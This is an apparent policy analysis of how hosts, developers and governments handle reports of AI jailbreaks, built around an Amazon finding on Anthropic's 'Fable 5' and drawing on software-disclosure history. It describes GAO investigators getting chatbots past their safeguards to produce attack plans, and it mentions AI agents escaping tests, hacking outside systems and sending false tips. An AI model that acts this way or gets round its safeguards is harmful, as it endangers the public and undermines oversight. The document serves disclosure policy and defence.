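No public evidence shows that Amazon wanted to harm Anthropic, win its customers or please the White House. These possible motives are inferred from Amazon's business. The financial evidence counts somewhat against sabotage, because Amazon was still buying Anthropic's shares that quarter and stood to lose heavily if their value fell. It doesn't rule sabotage out, since a chief executive might misjudge how officials would react or put another part of the business first.

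Jassy's broader warning is hard to interpret. He told officials that every leading model worried him, which would have been an odd way to damage one competitor, since Amazon sells several of those models. Yet a general warning may have made the jailbreak sound more dangerous than the researchers' results justified. Herrera and Nolan thought Jassy almost certainly knew of the tension between Anthropic and the administration, so he could have guessed that officials would not treat the finding as routine. This would make the call risky, but it doesn't show what he wanted to happen.

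After raising the finding, Amazon stayed out of the negotiations between Anthropic and the government. It may have wanted to remain neutral, been uncomfortable with the outcome, or stayed out because only Anthropic could repair the model.

### What the developer stands to lose

A fast, private report lets a developer correct a reporter who has misunderstood the result, or begin a repair before attackers learn the technique. But the developer also has reasons to downplay the report. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that admitting to a universal jailbreak damages a developer's reputation for withstanding such tests.

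Anthropic had money as well as its reputation at stake in June. According to Herrera and Nolan, it had recently raised $65 billion from investors and had filed paperwork to list its shares. It also had an agreement with Google for up to $20 billion in further financing, partly tied to revenue over the previous twelve months. Zinner reports that Google can defer some of this money if Anthropic misses the revenue targets. Anthropic said it had historically exceeded them, and a three-week withdrawal might not have changed that. A much longer one could have reduced both its revenue and its access to Google's money.

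These pressures don't prove that Anthropic understated the finding, but they do explain why a government might want more than the developer's word.

A developer may also worry that if someone uses a jailbroken model to cause harm, the victims might sue and ask what the developer knew beforehand. A written report, an internal severity rating and a decision to postpone the repair could help the victims show negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that this fear might discourage developers from recording the risks of their models. A developer might then prefer not to acknowledge a report, or discuss it only by phone.

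The evidence that fear of liability affects how companies handle vulnerability reports is indirect. In April 2026, OpenAI testified for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew some of its support after a public backlash. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start. OpenAI's testimony shows that it cared about liability but doesn't show that it ignored any report. SpaceXAI may have stayed silent after Barton-Cooper's email because it feared lawsuits, but an understaffed safety team could also explain the silence.

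Ignoring a report from a large host would be a poor legal strategy for a developer. A host such as Amazon would have its own dated copy, which a court could order it to produce. A developer that had received a clear warning and done nothing might look worse than one that had recorded a careful decision to wait. Developers probably have a stronger incentive to ignore a report from an unknown individual, who may have less evidence and less money for a lawsuit.

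A developer would also find it hard to punish a host for an unwelcome report. Anthropic depends on cloud companies for much of its revenue and computing power, and can't easily leave Amazon. Up to $15 billion in remaining financing from Amazon becomes available in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion in older loans to Anthropic. According to Zinner, when these fall due, Amazon can recover the money by reducing payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

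In a draft of the prospectus, obtained by Reuters and described in the Wallstreetcn article by 龙, Anthropic acknowledged that dependence on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and make it harder to get computing power. It also noted that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which might influence how they allocate computing power and promote its models. These warnings were about business rather than jailbreak reports, but the same dependence might make Anthropic reluctant to object if a host handled a report badly.

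### Should conflicts of interest keep hosts from going to governments?

One could argue that a host with so many interests should tell only the developer. Officials may not know enough about the model to recognise an exaggerated report, and they may act before the developer can answer. A host could also mislead officials about which models are dangerous without making a false statement, if it tested a rival's models intensively, tested its own lightly and reported only what it found in the rival's.

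The June events show why this concern matters. Amazon was one of at least five companies that raised concerns with officials before the export controls, according to Axios reporting cited by GeekWire. The names and messages of the others are not public, so outsiders can't check whether any of them competed with Anthropic or offered evidence. If companies can influence a ban through private calls, they have a clear incentive to make such calls about their competitors.

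But a ban on such reports would silence some of the people best placed to find serious flaws. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its release. Large hosts employ security specialists and run models from several developers, which they can compare. They may also see attacks in their customers' traffic that a university researcher could not. An outside researcher replacing them would need access to the model, money for testing and some protection from the developer's usage rules.

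Reporters with no conflicts of interest would also be hard to find. FAR.AI tests models for developers, including OpenAI, and for governments. Anthropic chose Katie Moussouris to review Amazon's report. The developer has more to lose from an unfavourable finding than any of them, so it has the strongest reason to call a jailbreak minor. If hosts could report only to the developer, it would decide whether officials heard about the jailbreak.

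A bar on hosts would also address only the danger that a host might exaggerate a jailbreak to hurt a competitor. A host that owned $74 billion of the developer might instead say nothing about a serious jailbreak, to protect its investment. Silence may be the greater danger with Amazon and Google, and the public is less likely to discover it. An exaggerated report usually leads to a dispute in which the developer can defend itself, but if the host and developer both keep quiet, others may not notice the problem.

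The host's motives also matter less when others can check its evidence. If an AWS researcher gives officials and Anthropic the exact prompts, the code and the model's answers, both can repeat the test, and Anthropic can challenge an exaggeration within hours. When a chief executive describes the finding by phone, officials have to take more on trust. In June, officials asked the NSA to look at Amazon's findings, but Anthropic says the government gave the company only verbal evidence.

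A host's conflicts of interest are therefore a better reason to set conditions on its report than to ban it. The host could state how much of the developer it owns and which competing models it sells. It could also run the same test on those models and include the results, which would help officials notice if it had singled out a competitor.

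## What must be reported to governments, and what do they do with it?

No US law appears to have required Amazon to tell officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak, or Anthropic to tell them once it knew. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no federal law clearly requires companies to report even a "breakout", in which an AI agent gets out of a test and hacks someone else's computers. Three states and the European Union have passed reporting laws, but these are aimed at developers and mostly concern harm that has already happened. In October 2026 the White House began to demand earlier warnings, without naming a law that entitles it to them.

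### The state and European laws

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | To whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" involving their own models | The state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
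| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Essentially the same incidents | An oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same incidents | State authorities, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents" | The European Commission's AI Office, without undue delay |

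SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to the model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means, roughly, that the model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage.
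- The developer loses control of the model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- The model deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A newly discovered jailbreak is not a critical safety incident. Suppose an AWS researcher finds a universal jailbreak of Claude that would help anyone attack a power grid. Anthropic would have nothing to report to California, because the researcher hasn't touched the parameters, Anthropic still controls the model, and nobody has been hurt. Even a billion-dollar attack might not count if criminals directed each step, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The 24-hour deadline doesn't change this, since it applies only to critical safety incidents.

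The California law places no duty on companies merely for hosting a model. Amazon would have to report an incident involving a frontier model it had trained itself, but not one involving Claude. Amazon could still report voluntarily, because the Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public as well as from developers, but that channel is also meant for critical safety incidents.

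California's office mainly collects and passes on information. It may share a report with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the office has to publish an anonymised summary each year. If a large developer fails to report, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

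New York came closer to covering jailbreaks in the bill its legislature passed in June 2025. The bill covered the "unauthorized use" of a model and the critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of severe harm. A serious jailbreak might have met that test before anyone used it in an attack. The state later adopted California's narrower wording. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition that the three states now share. If an agent that hacks a real company doesn't meet it, a jailbreak that researchers have tried only on test code doesn't either.

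The EU also defines a serious incident by its results, which must include death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches count as well. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice accept fixed reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of infrastructure and up to 15 days for some other harms. A jailbreak with no victim appears to fall outside all of this.

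A "provider" under the EU law is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Anthropic therefore remains the provider of Claude when AWS sells it. A host might become a provider itself by heavily modifying a model, but probably not by running an unmodified copy.

One part of the AI Act comes closest, among these laws, to a rule on who should hear first. A business that uses a high-risk AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, will have to report a serious incident immediately to the provider and then immediately to the authorities, so the developer would hear only hours before the government. This duty hasn't taken effect yet, and it applies to the businesses using such systems, not to the cloud companies that supply them.

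US federal law requires hosts to report one kind of misuse. An online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material has to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes such reports to the police. If a Bedrock customer used a jailbroken model to make such images, AWS would probably have to report the images, but it wouldn't have to tell anyone how the jailbreak worked.

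Reporting an incident can also lead to an investigation of the company. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI notified the AI Office. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack. Other companies might therefore keep quiet when they are unsure whether they must report, but this is risky because a regulator that discovered the incident itself would presumably be less forgiving.

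### Executive Order 14409 and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Ten days before the export controls on Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It required agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. Participating developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities.

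The order doesn't require anyone to report a jailbreak. Under its terms, the section on AI models can't be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval before release. That limit did not protect Fable 5, because the Commerce Department relied on export law and the order left agencies' existing powers unchanged. A developer can therefore cooperate fully with the voluntary framework and still receive a compulsory order under another law.

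Officials met the leading developers in August to discuss the framework but announced no agreements, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* noted that officials told the companies the tests would not include open-weight models. AI Now Institute's *the new secret white house ai rulebook* reported that only participating companies would see the details. Outsiders therefore can't check whether participants have agreed to report jailbreaks they discover after a model's release. A host that doesn't take part can't know which flaws officials would want reported.

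The order also created a clearinghouse, which the White House unveiled in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury manages it, with contributions from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Defense Department, software maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes an online platform where outsiders can report security holes they found with AI. Officials said the clearinghouse was already receiving reports and deciding which holes to patch first when it was announced.

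Gold Eagle was designed to handle software vulnerabilities rather than jailbreaks. Suppose a bank uses Claude to check its systems, and Claude finds a hole in a logging program that thousands of companies use. Gold Eagle can confirm the hole, alert the people who maintain the program and help distribute the patch. If an AWS researcher instead gets Claude to write attack code that it should refuse to write, the weakness is in Claude's safeguards, which only Anthropic can repair. The order describes scanning for "software vulnerabilities" and distributing patches, which is not how anyone repairs a jailbreak, even though a classifier is arguably software too.

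The same research can reveal both a flaw in other software and a way to jailbreak a model. If a jailbroken model discovers an unknown flaw in hospital software, the flaw should be reported to the software's maker and perhaps to Gold Eagle, while the jailbreak should be reported to the model's developer. The researcher would do well to keep the two reports separate, because hospitals need to know about the flaw, but sending the prompt that exposed it to every participant in the clearinghouse would spread the jailbreak. Amazon's tests on Fable 5 produced nothing for Gold Eagle to act on, because the researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted.

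Gold Eagle might later be able to accept jailbreak reports. The White House built the clearinghouse's reporting platform with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, so staff there have experience with such reports from the two jailbreaks of 2025. But Gold Eagle would need a wider remit and a way to test AI safeguards.

### The September accord and the October demand

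On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Their leaders agreed that companies which train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls:

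- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of the above

Information about a flaw would therefore go to the company's board. Mascellino's summary includes no requirement for a company to tell the government, another developer or a host.

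Of the three large cloud hosts, only Google signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft did not, although Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Jeff Bezos and Satya Nadella attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed the text. The phrase "train and deploy" might have covered Amazon's sale of Claude, but the accord can hardly bind a company that did not sign it.

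The accord has no legal force, even for those that signed it. It sets no penalties or timetable and creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

Ten days later, the administration's tone changed. Anthropic had told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Police in Philadelphia said they had received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model. On October 9, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had just set up, responded with a statement to all AI companies. They said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that the process is "not optional". *Anthropic breaches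 spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

The officials cited no statute. They referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, presumably the September accord, but the accord seems to contain no promise to notify the government. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear. A task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one. Congress would have to pass a law, or an agency make a rule under an existing law.

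Companies may comply anyway, because some want federal contracts and all of them saw in June how quickly the government could take a model off the market. The demand is therefore stronger in practice than the accord, though neither would be easy to enforce in court.

It is less clear that the October statement covers a harmless jailbreak found by a host. The officials wrote about incidents with victims and about companies' own models, whereas Amazon's researchers found a weakness in another company's model and harmed nobody. But the task force is planning a broader reporting system for AI companies. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, will build it under a charter the task force adopted at its first official meeting, on October 15. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the system should give the government early warning of breaches,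 hacks and jailbreaks.

The charter gives the task force 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. The officials did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, so the reporting system may remain formally voluntary. It is also unclear whether hosts will have to use it. If hosts must, a requirement to report "immediately" would leave a developer no time to test a claim before officials heard it. Anthropic might also be wary of where the system is housed, given its dispute with the Defense Department.

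### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic made its own promises on June 30, the day the export controls ended. It said it will quickly investigate any significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse it identifies, judge their urgency and notify the "appropriate government counterparts". It also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them, to show the government its reports on misuse before publishing them, and to take part in the clearinghouse.

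The promise covers jailbreaks that have caused no harm, so it goes further than any of the laws above. If the promise had been in place in early June, and if Anthropic had considered Amazon's finding significant, officials might have learned of it from Anthropic, along with an explanation. But Anthropic thought the finding was minor, so it could have decided that the promise didn't require a report.

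Anthropic set no deadline and didn't define "significant". It investigates before it notifies anyone, which spares officials from false alarms but lets Anthropic decide when to report. Tying the commitment to its draft severity scale would help. Anthropic could promise, for example, to report every high or critical jailbreak within two days of confirming it. It also didn't commit to telling AWS, Google or Microsoft when it tells the government, although they may hold the records that would show whether anyone had used the jailbreak.

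The promise also depends on knowing whom to contact. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A named contact, agreed in advance, would have avoided part of the problem.

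The promise to share misuse reports early may be the more useful one. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to use its model to build missiles. An intelligence agency would want to know about such an attempt before the public did.

Yet Congress has had trouble finding out what agencies do with such information. After Anthropic disclosed in late 2025 that a China-linked group had used Claude in a hacking campaign, Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they asked what his office had discussed with Anthropic, how other agencies had responded and whether the White House knew of similar incidents. A company that warns the government may know even less than the senators about what agencies do with the warning.

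### Cooperative testing and compulsion

Governments have done much of their work on jailbreaks in cooperation with developers. CAISI and the UK's AISI try to get past a model's safeguards with the developer's consent, tell the developer what worked and test again after the fix. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test models before release, according to Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government*. Anthropic has since offered officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, with its technical staff working alongside them.

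Developers have good reasons to accept outside testing. They get expert scrutiny and can influence standards that may later become law, but they also take a risk by showing closely guarded products to outsiders. The arrangement works only while developers expect testers to treat the flaws they find as problems to fix.

Neither institute can order a company to withdraw a model. AISI is a research body within the British government, not a regulator. CAISI tests models by agreement, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which used its export powers against Fable 5. A host deciding where to send a jailbreak might reasonably treat the two institutes differently, because AISI could help confirm the finding with little danger that the British government would shut the model down the next day. CAISI's testers may be just as cautious, but their department can act on what they find.

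Compulsion also affects companies that had nothing to do with the original report. In August, a group of senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that uncertainty over access might lead developers to delay releases, customers to avoid relying on US models, and allies to wonder whether those models would be available when needed. The senators added that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 suspension. One share price is weak evidence, since investors may have had other reasons to buy, but the argument about customers is sensible, because a hospital that loses a model overnight will think harder about depending on it again.

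Companies could make fewer voluntary reports if they fear compulsion. If Amazon expects a phone call about a minor flaw to end in a ban, it may wait until it is sure the flaw is serious, which would leave officials less time to act. A developer has even more reason to wait. A government that wants early warnings therefore has reason to use its powers rarely and to explain beforehand what would lead it to use them.

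But officials can't promise never to act, since a developer might refuse to fix a jailbreak that gives working help with a biological weapon. The threat of an order also gives a developer a reason to take the testers seriously.

### Could an agency keep a jailbreak secret?

A government may want to use a flaw as well as fix it. When a US agency discovers an unknown hole in commercial software, it can tell the manufacturer or keep the hole for spying and law enforcement. Agencies settle this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, it works roughly as follows:

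1. The agency that found the flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends either disclosing or restricting it.
2. The secretariat alerts the other agencies with an interest, which have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, they discuss the case, and a board with members from the intelligence agencies and departments such as Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security decides. It votes if it can't reach a consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal.
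4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the manufacturer within seven business days. If the board chooses secrecy, it looks at the flaw again every year.

The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do. It weighs these risks against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work, and also considers relations with companies and other countries.

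It is doubtful that the process could apply to a jailbreak. The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit, and a gap in a safety classifier might fit. But the charter excludes the misuse of a product's available features to make it operate in a non-standard way, which describes many jailbreaks quite well. The process also covers only flaws that the manufacturer doesn't know about, so it would not have applied to Amazon's finding once Anthropic had the report.

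An agency would usually gain less from a secret jailbreak of an American model than from a secret flaw in a phone. The phone flaw lets it read someone else's messages, while the jailbreak mostly lets it get help from the model. A US agency may be able to get that help by agreement, from a version with fewer safeguards such as Mythos 5.

There could be exceptions. An agency might value a way past a model's safeguards if it wanted help with the uses Anthropic had refused the Defense Department, such as mass domestic surveillance. A jailbreak of a foreign model could be even more valuable. If another country's army relied on that model, a secret way to make it misbehave might be as useful as any software flaw. No public evidence shows that a US agency has kept a jailbreak for either purpose.

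Keeping a technique secret would also be risky. Criminals might discover the same technique, perhaps as quickly as Amazon found its own, and the developer would not know there was anything to repair.

A host should still consider which agency it is telling. The NSA defends government systems but also collects intelligence, and it runs the secretariat that handles secret flaws. It also decides which models the June order covers, and it checked Amazon's findings. CAISI has a much simpler interest in better safeguards. If a host reports to the developer and the government at the same time, no agency can keep the jailbreak from the company that can fix it.

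### When a government body finds the jailbreak

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four popular chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Hassan had asked it to study how criminals and terrorists could misuse AI. GAO tested each chatbot once, randomly assigning two to a scenario about a bomb attack and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid.

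All four chatbots at first refused, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques, and each chatbot produced a detailed attack plan in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The investigators judged the plans viable after checking them through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a city's bomb squad.

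GAO tested each chatbot only once and did not say which chatbot produced which plan, so the results can't show which company's safeguards are strongest. The information in the plans was not new, but GAO explained that the chatbots combined it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. That is a real capability gain, though not the largest one. The result is still alarming because the techniques were well known and the plans concerned mass murder.

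GAO addressed its report to Hassan on October 16 and released it to the public on November 18. It left out specific results and information about the models to avoid helping attackers. Before publication, GAO interviewed officials from the four developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and all four supplied comments for the report. GAO shared its findings with the companies "upon request", according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

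It isn't clear how much detail the developers received, or when. If they had to request the evidence, a developer that didn't know what to ask for might have waited months for proof that its safeguards had failed. The developers told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, but those improvements could have been part of their normal work. It would have been better to send each developer its own transcripts within days of the test and keep the plans confidential from everyone else.

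GAO's summary doesn't mention the investigators telling the cloud hosts. The investigators tested public chatbots, whose safeguards may differ from those on a service such as Bedrock. But the underlying models may be the same, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have had reason to check whether the techniques worked on their own services.

The official response was much slower than in June. GAO can't restrict a product, and its findings didn't lead to an order taking any chatbot off the market. *Senator Vows AI Hearings After Watchdog Gets Platforms to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in the new year, is preparing hearings instead. Half a year passed between GAO's tests, which involved plans for mass killing, and the report to Hassan, whereas the government restricted the model in about a day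 after Amazon's finding, which involved known or planted software flaws. The difference in speed had more to do with who received each finding, and what powers they had, than with which finding was more dangerous.

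## What has happened in software security when vendors or governments were told first?

Researchers and software companies have argued for decades about who should hear of a flaw first and how long the recipient may keep it secret. Economists have modelled these choices and measured how they affect repairs. In some well-documented cases, someone told the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) before any government. China, by contrast, requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days.

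### Why vendors repair flaws late

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor that chooses when to release a patch and a public body that chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. Attackers may find the flaw independently, so each day without a patch exposes users to losses. The vendor bears only part of those losses, through lost sales or a damaged reputation, but pays the whole cost of releasing a patch sooner, so it tends to release the patch later than would be best for society. A disclosure deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, because attacks increase once the flaw is public, and so do the losses the vendor bears.

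An example with invented figures shows how much the length of the deadline matters. Suppose the repair costs $9 million divided by the number of days the vendor takes, so a 30-day repair costs $300,000 and a 60-day repair costs $150,000. Until the patch arrives, attacks cause losses of $10,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $50,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

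| Deadline | Vendor releases the patch | Cost of the repair | Losses from attacks | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 60 | $150,000 | $600,000 | $750,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 30 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Day 10 | Day 27 | $333,000 | $950,000 | $1,283,000 |

Without a deadline, the vendor does best by waiting until day 60, when the repair and its share of the losses come to $300,000. Patching on day 30 would save society $150,000 but cost the vendor $375,000. With a 30-day deadline, waiting until day 60 would cost the vendor $600,000, so it patches on day 30. Meeting a 10-day deadline would cost the vendor more than missing it, so the vendor misses it, and attackers have 17 days to use the published flaw before a patch is available.

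Arora and colleagues also considered workarounds, such as switching off the faulty feature until the patch arrives. If many users can protect themselves this way, earlier publication becomes more attractive, but it can hurt users who have no workaround. A host's own filter against a jailbreak is a similar workaround, since it protects only that host's customers.

Publishing a flaw seems to speed up its repair. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, raising a vendor's daily chance of finishing a patch from 1% to 2.5% would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40. But publication doesn't happen at random. A flaw may become public because criminals are already using it, which would make the vendor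 hurry anyway.

### Project Zero tells the vendor first and sets a date

Google's Project Zero team has searched for flaws in widely used software, including its competitors' products, since 2014. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that the team reports a flaw directly to whoever has to write the fix. By default, it refuses to share the report with anyone else, even organisations that the flaw affects. The team has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

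For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors set the timetable. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Google's Project Zero team then gave vendors 90 days before it would publish the details. By July 2025 it had set this deadline for more than 2,100 flaws, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time.

Schoen (2022), a member of Project Zero, reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the team's findings in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. The team's disclosure deadline probably explains some of the drop, but the team also changed which products it tested, and most vendors received few reports. Vendors may also have prioritized Project Zero's reports over other researchers' because they came with a threat of publication. In that case, some of the improvement came from delaying fixes for flaws that other researchers had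 found.

Project Zero also helps show whether a competitor can be trusted to report flaws. Of the 376 flaws it reported between 2019 and 2021, 26% were in Microsoft's products, 23% in Apple's and 16% in Google's own. Google fixed its flaws in 44 days on average, while Apple took 69 and Microsoft 83, so the published comparison made Google look good. But anyone can check the reports once they are public. Google's product teams also get the same deadline as everyone else, and normally can't read reports about other companies' software before publication. Amazon had no known rules like these when it found the Fable 5 jailbreak.

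Until recently, Project Zero also published the details of any finding that a vendor said it would not fix. A vendor that denied a finding was a security problem could hardly insist on keeping it secret. Such disputes were rare in ordinary software, where vendors declined to fix only 14 of those 376 flaws, but they would probably be more common with jailbreaks.

Google Project Zero changed its disclosure policy on November 13, 2026, because of AI. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, wrote that attackers can now find flaws faster and work out how to exploit one almost as soon as they see the patch. Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It will now publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. If attackers are already using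 a flaw, Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows only seven days.

Vendors had warned the team against cutting the period at once. They said this could expose users to unfixed flaws, as in the 10-day example above, and some vendors might stop trying to meet the deadline. They also worried that staff would fix a minor flaw with a deadline before a more serious one that had none.

Project Zero doesn't vary the deadline with severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. This is a reasonable objection to letting a developer delay acting on a "minor" finding indefinitely, but a weaker one to using severity to decide whom to tell. The team also reports only flaws it already considers substantial.

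Project Zero's record is good evidence that a vendor with a firm 90-day deadline will usually fix a flaw in time. It provides almost no evidence on whether a government should be told about the flaw during that period, because the team's standard procedure doesn't include telling one.

### Intel told its partners before the US government

Project Zero's longest extension was 216 days, for Meltdown and Spectre, two sets of flaws in the design of computer processors. The flaws could let a program read data it should not have been able to see, which on a cloud server might include another customer's passwords.

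The team told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws on June 1, 2017. Over the following months, large technology companies joined the embargo so they could prepare fixes. Intel did not tell US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, until January 3, 2018, after the technology site The Register had begun reporting the flaws. Intel explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of attackers using them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said it had let the chipmakers decide whether to tell officials.

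The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had given early warnings to some Chinese companies, including Lenovo and Alibaba. Security specialists worried that the Chinese government might have learned of the flaws from these companies before the US government knew about them. The worry was plausible, but the Journal had no evidence that this had happened.

The companies had planned to publish on January 9, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and worked out part of the reason. By then the largest cloud companies had protected most of their servers. Smaller cloud companies that had not been warned had to start work after the news broke. Seven months was not enough for some repairs, and in late January Intel told customers to stop installing certain updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

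The case shows that several companies can keep a serious flaw secret for months, and that hosts can use the time to protect their customers. It also shows that a vendor that chooses who is told may favour its biggest partners. It doesn't show whether telling US officials in 2017 would have helped. They couldn't have repaired the processors, but they could have prepared to protect the government's own computers.

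### Alibaba told the developers before its own government

The Log4j case is closer to Amazon's, because a cloud company found a severe flaw in someone else's software. The flaw was Log4Shell, which Anthropic uses in its severity example. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, later investigated how the flaw became public.

Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported the Log4j flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the software, on November 24, 2021. According to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology heard of it from a third party on December 9. CBS News reported that the Chinese government told the review board that Alibaba itself reported the flaw to the ministry on December 13, which was 19 days after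 Chen's report to Apache.

Before Apache released its patch, someone at BoundaryX, a Chinese security firm, posted the flaw and working attack code on the social network WeChat, and widespread attacks followed. According to the security newsletter Risky Business, the board found no evidence of attacks before the flaw became public, and it couldn't say for certain how BoundaryX's researcher had discovered the flaw. Log4j is open-source software, so the researcher may have noticed the fix while Apache was preparing it in public.

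On December 22 the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021) cited state-backed media, which said the company had failed to report and address the flaw promptly. But Robert Silvers, a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told reporters that "Alibaba did the right thing," according to CyberScoop.

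It is unclear whether Alibaba broke the law. A regulation that took effect in September 2021 requires companies to report flaws to the ministry within 48 hours. The South China Morning Post reported that this duty covers a company's own products, and that the regulation only "encourages" reports about other people's software. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) read it more broadly in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They wrote that companies must also report flaws in products they use, and took Alibaba's treatment as a sign that researchers must report flaws in other companies' code. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) raised the possibility that the ministry relied on a clause in Alibaba's partnership contract. If so, Alibaba got into trouble as a government partner, and a US cloud company with government contracts might face similar pressure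 even without a general reporting law.

### What China does with the reports

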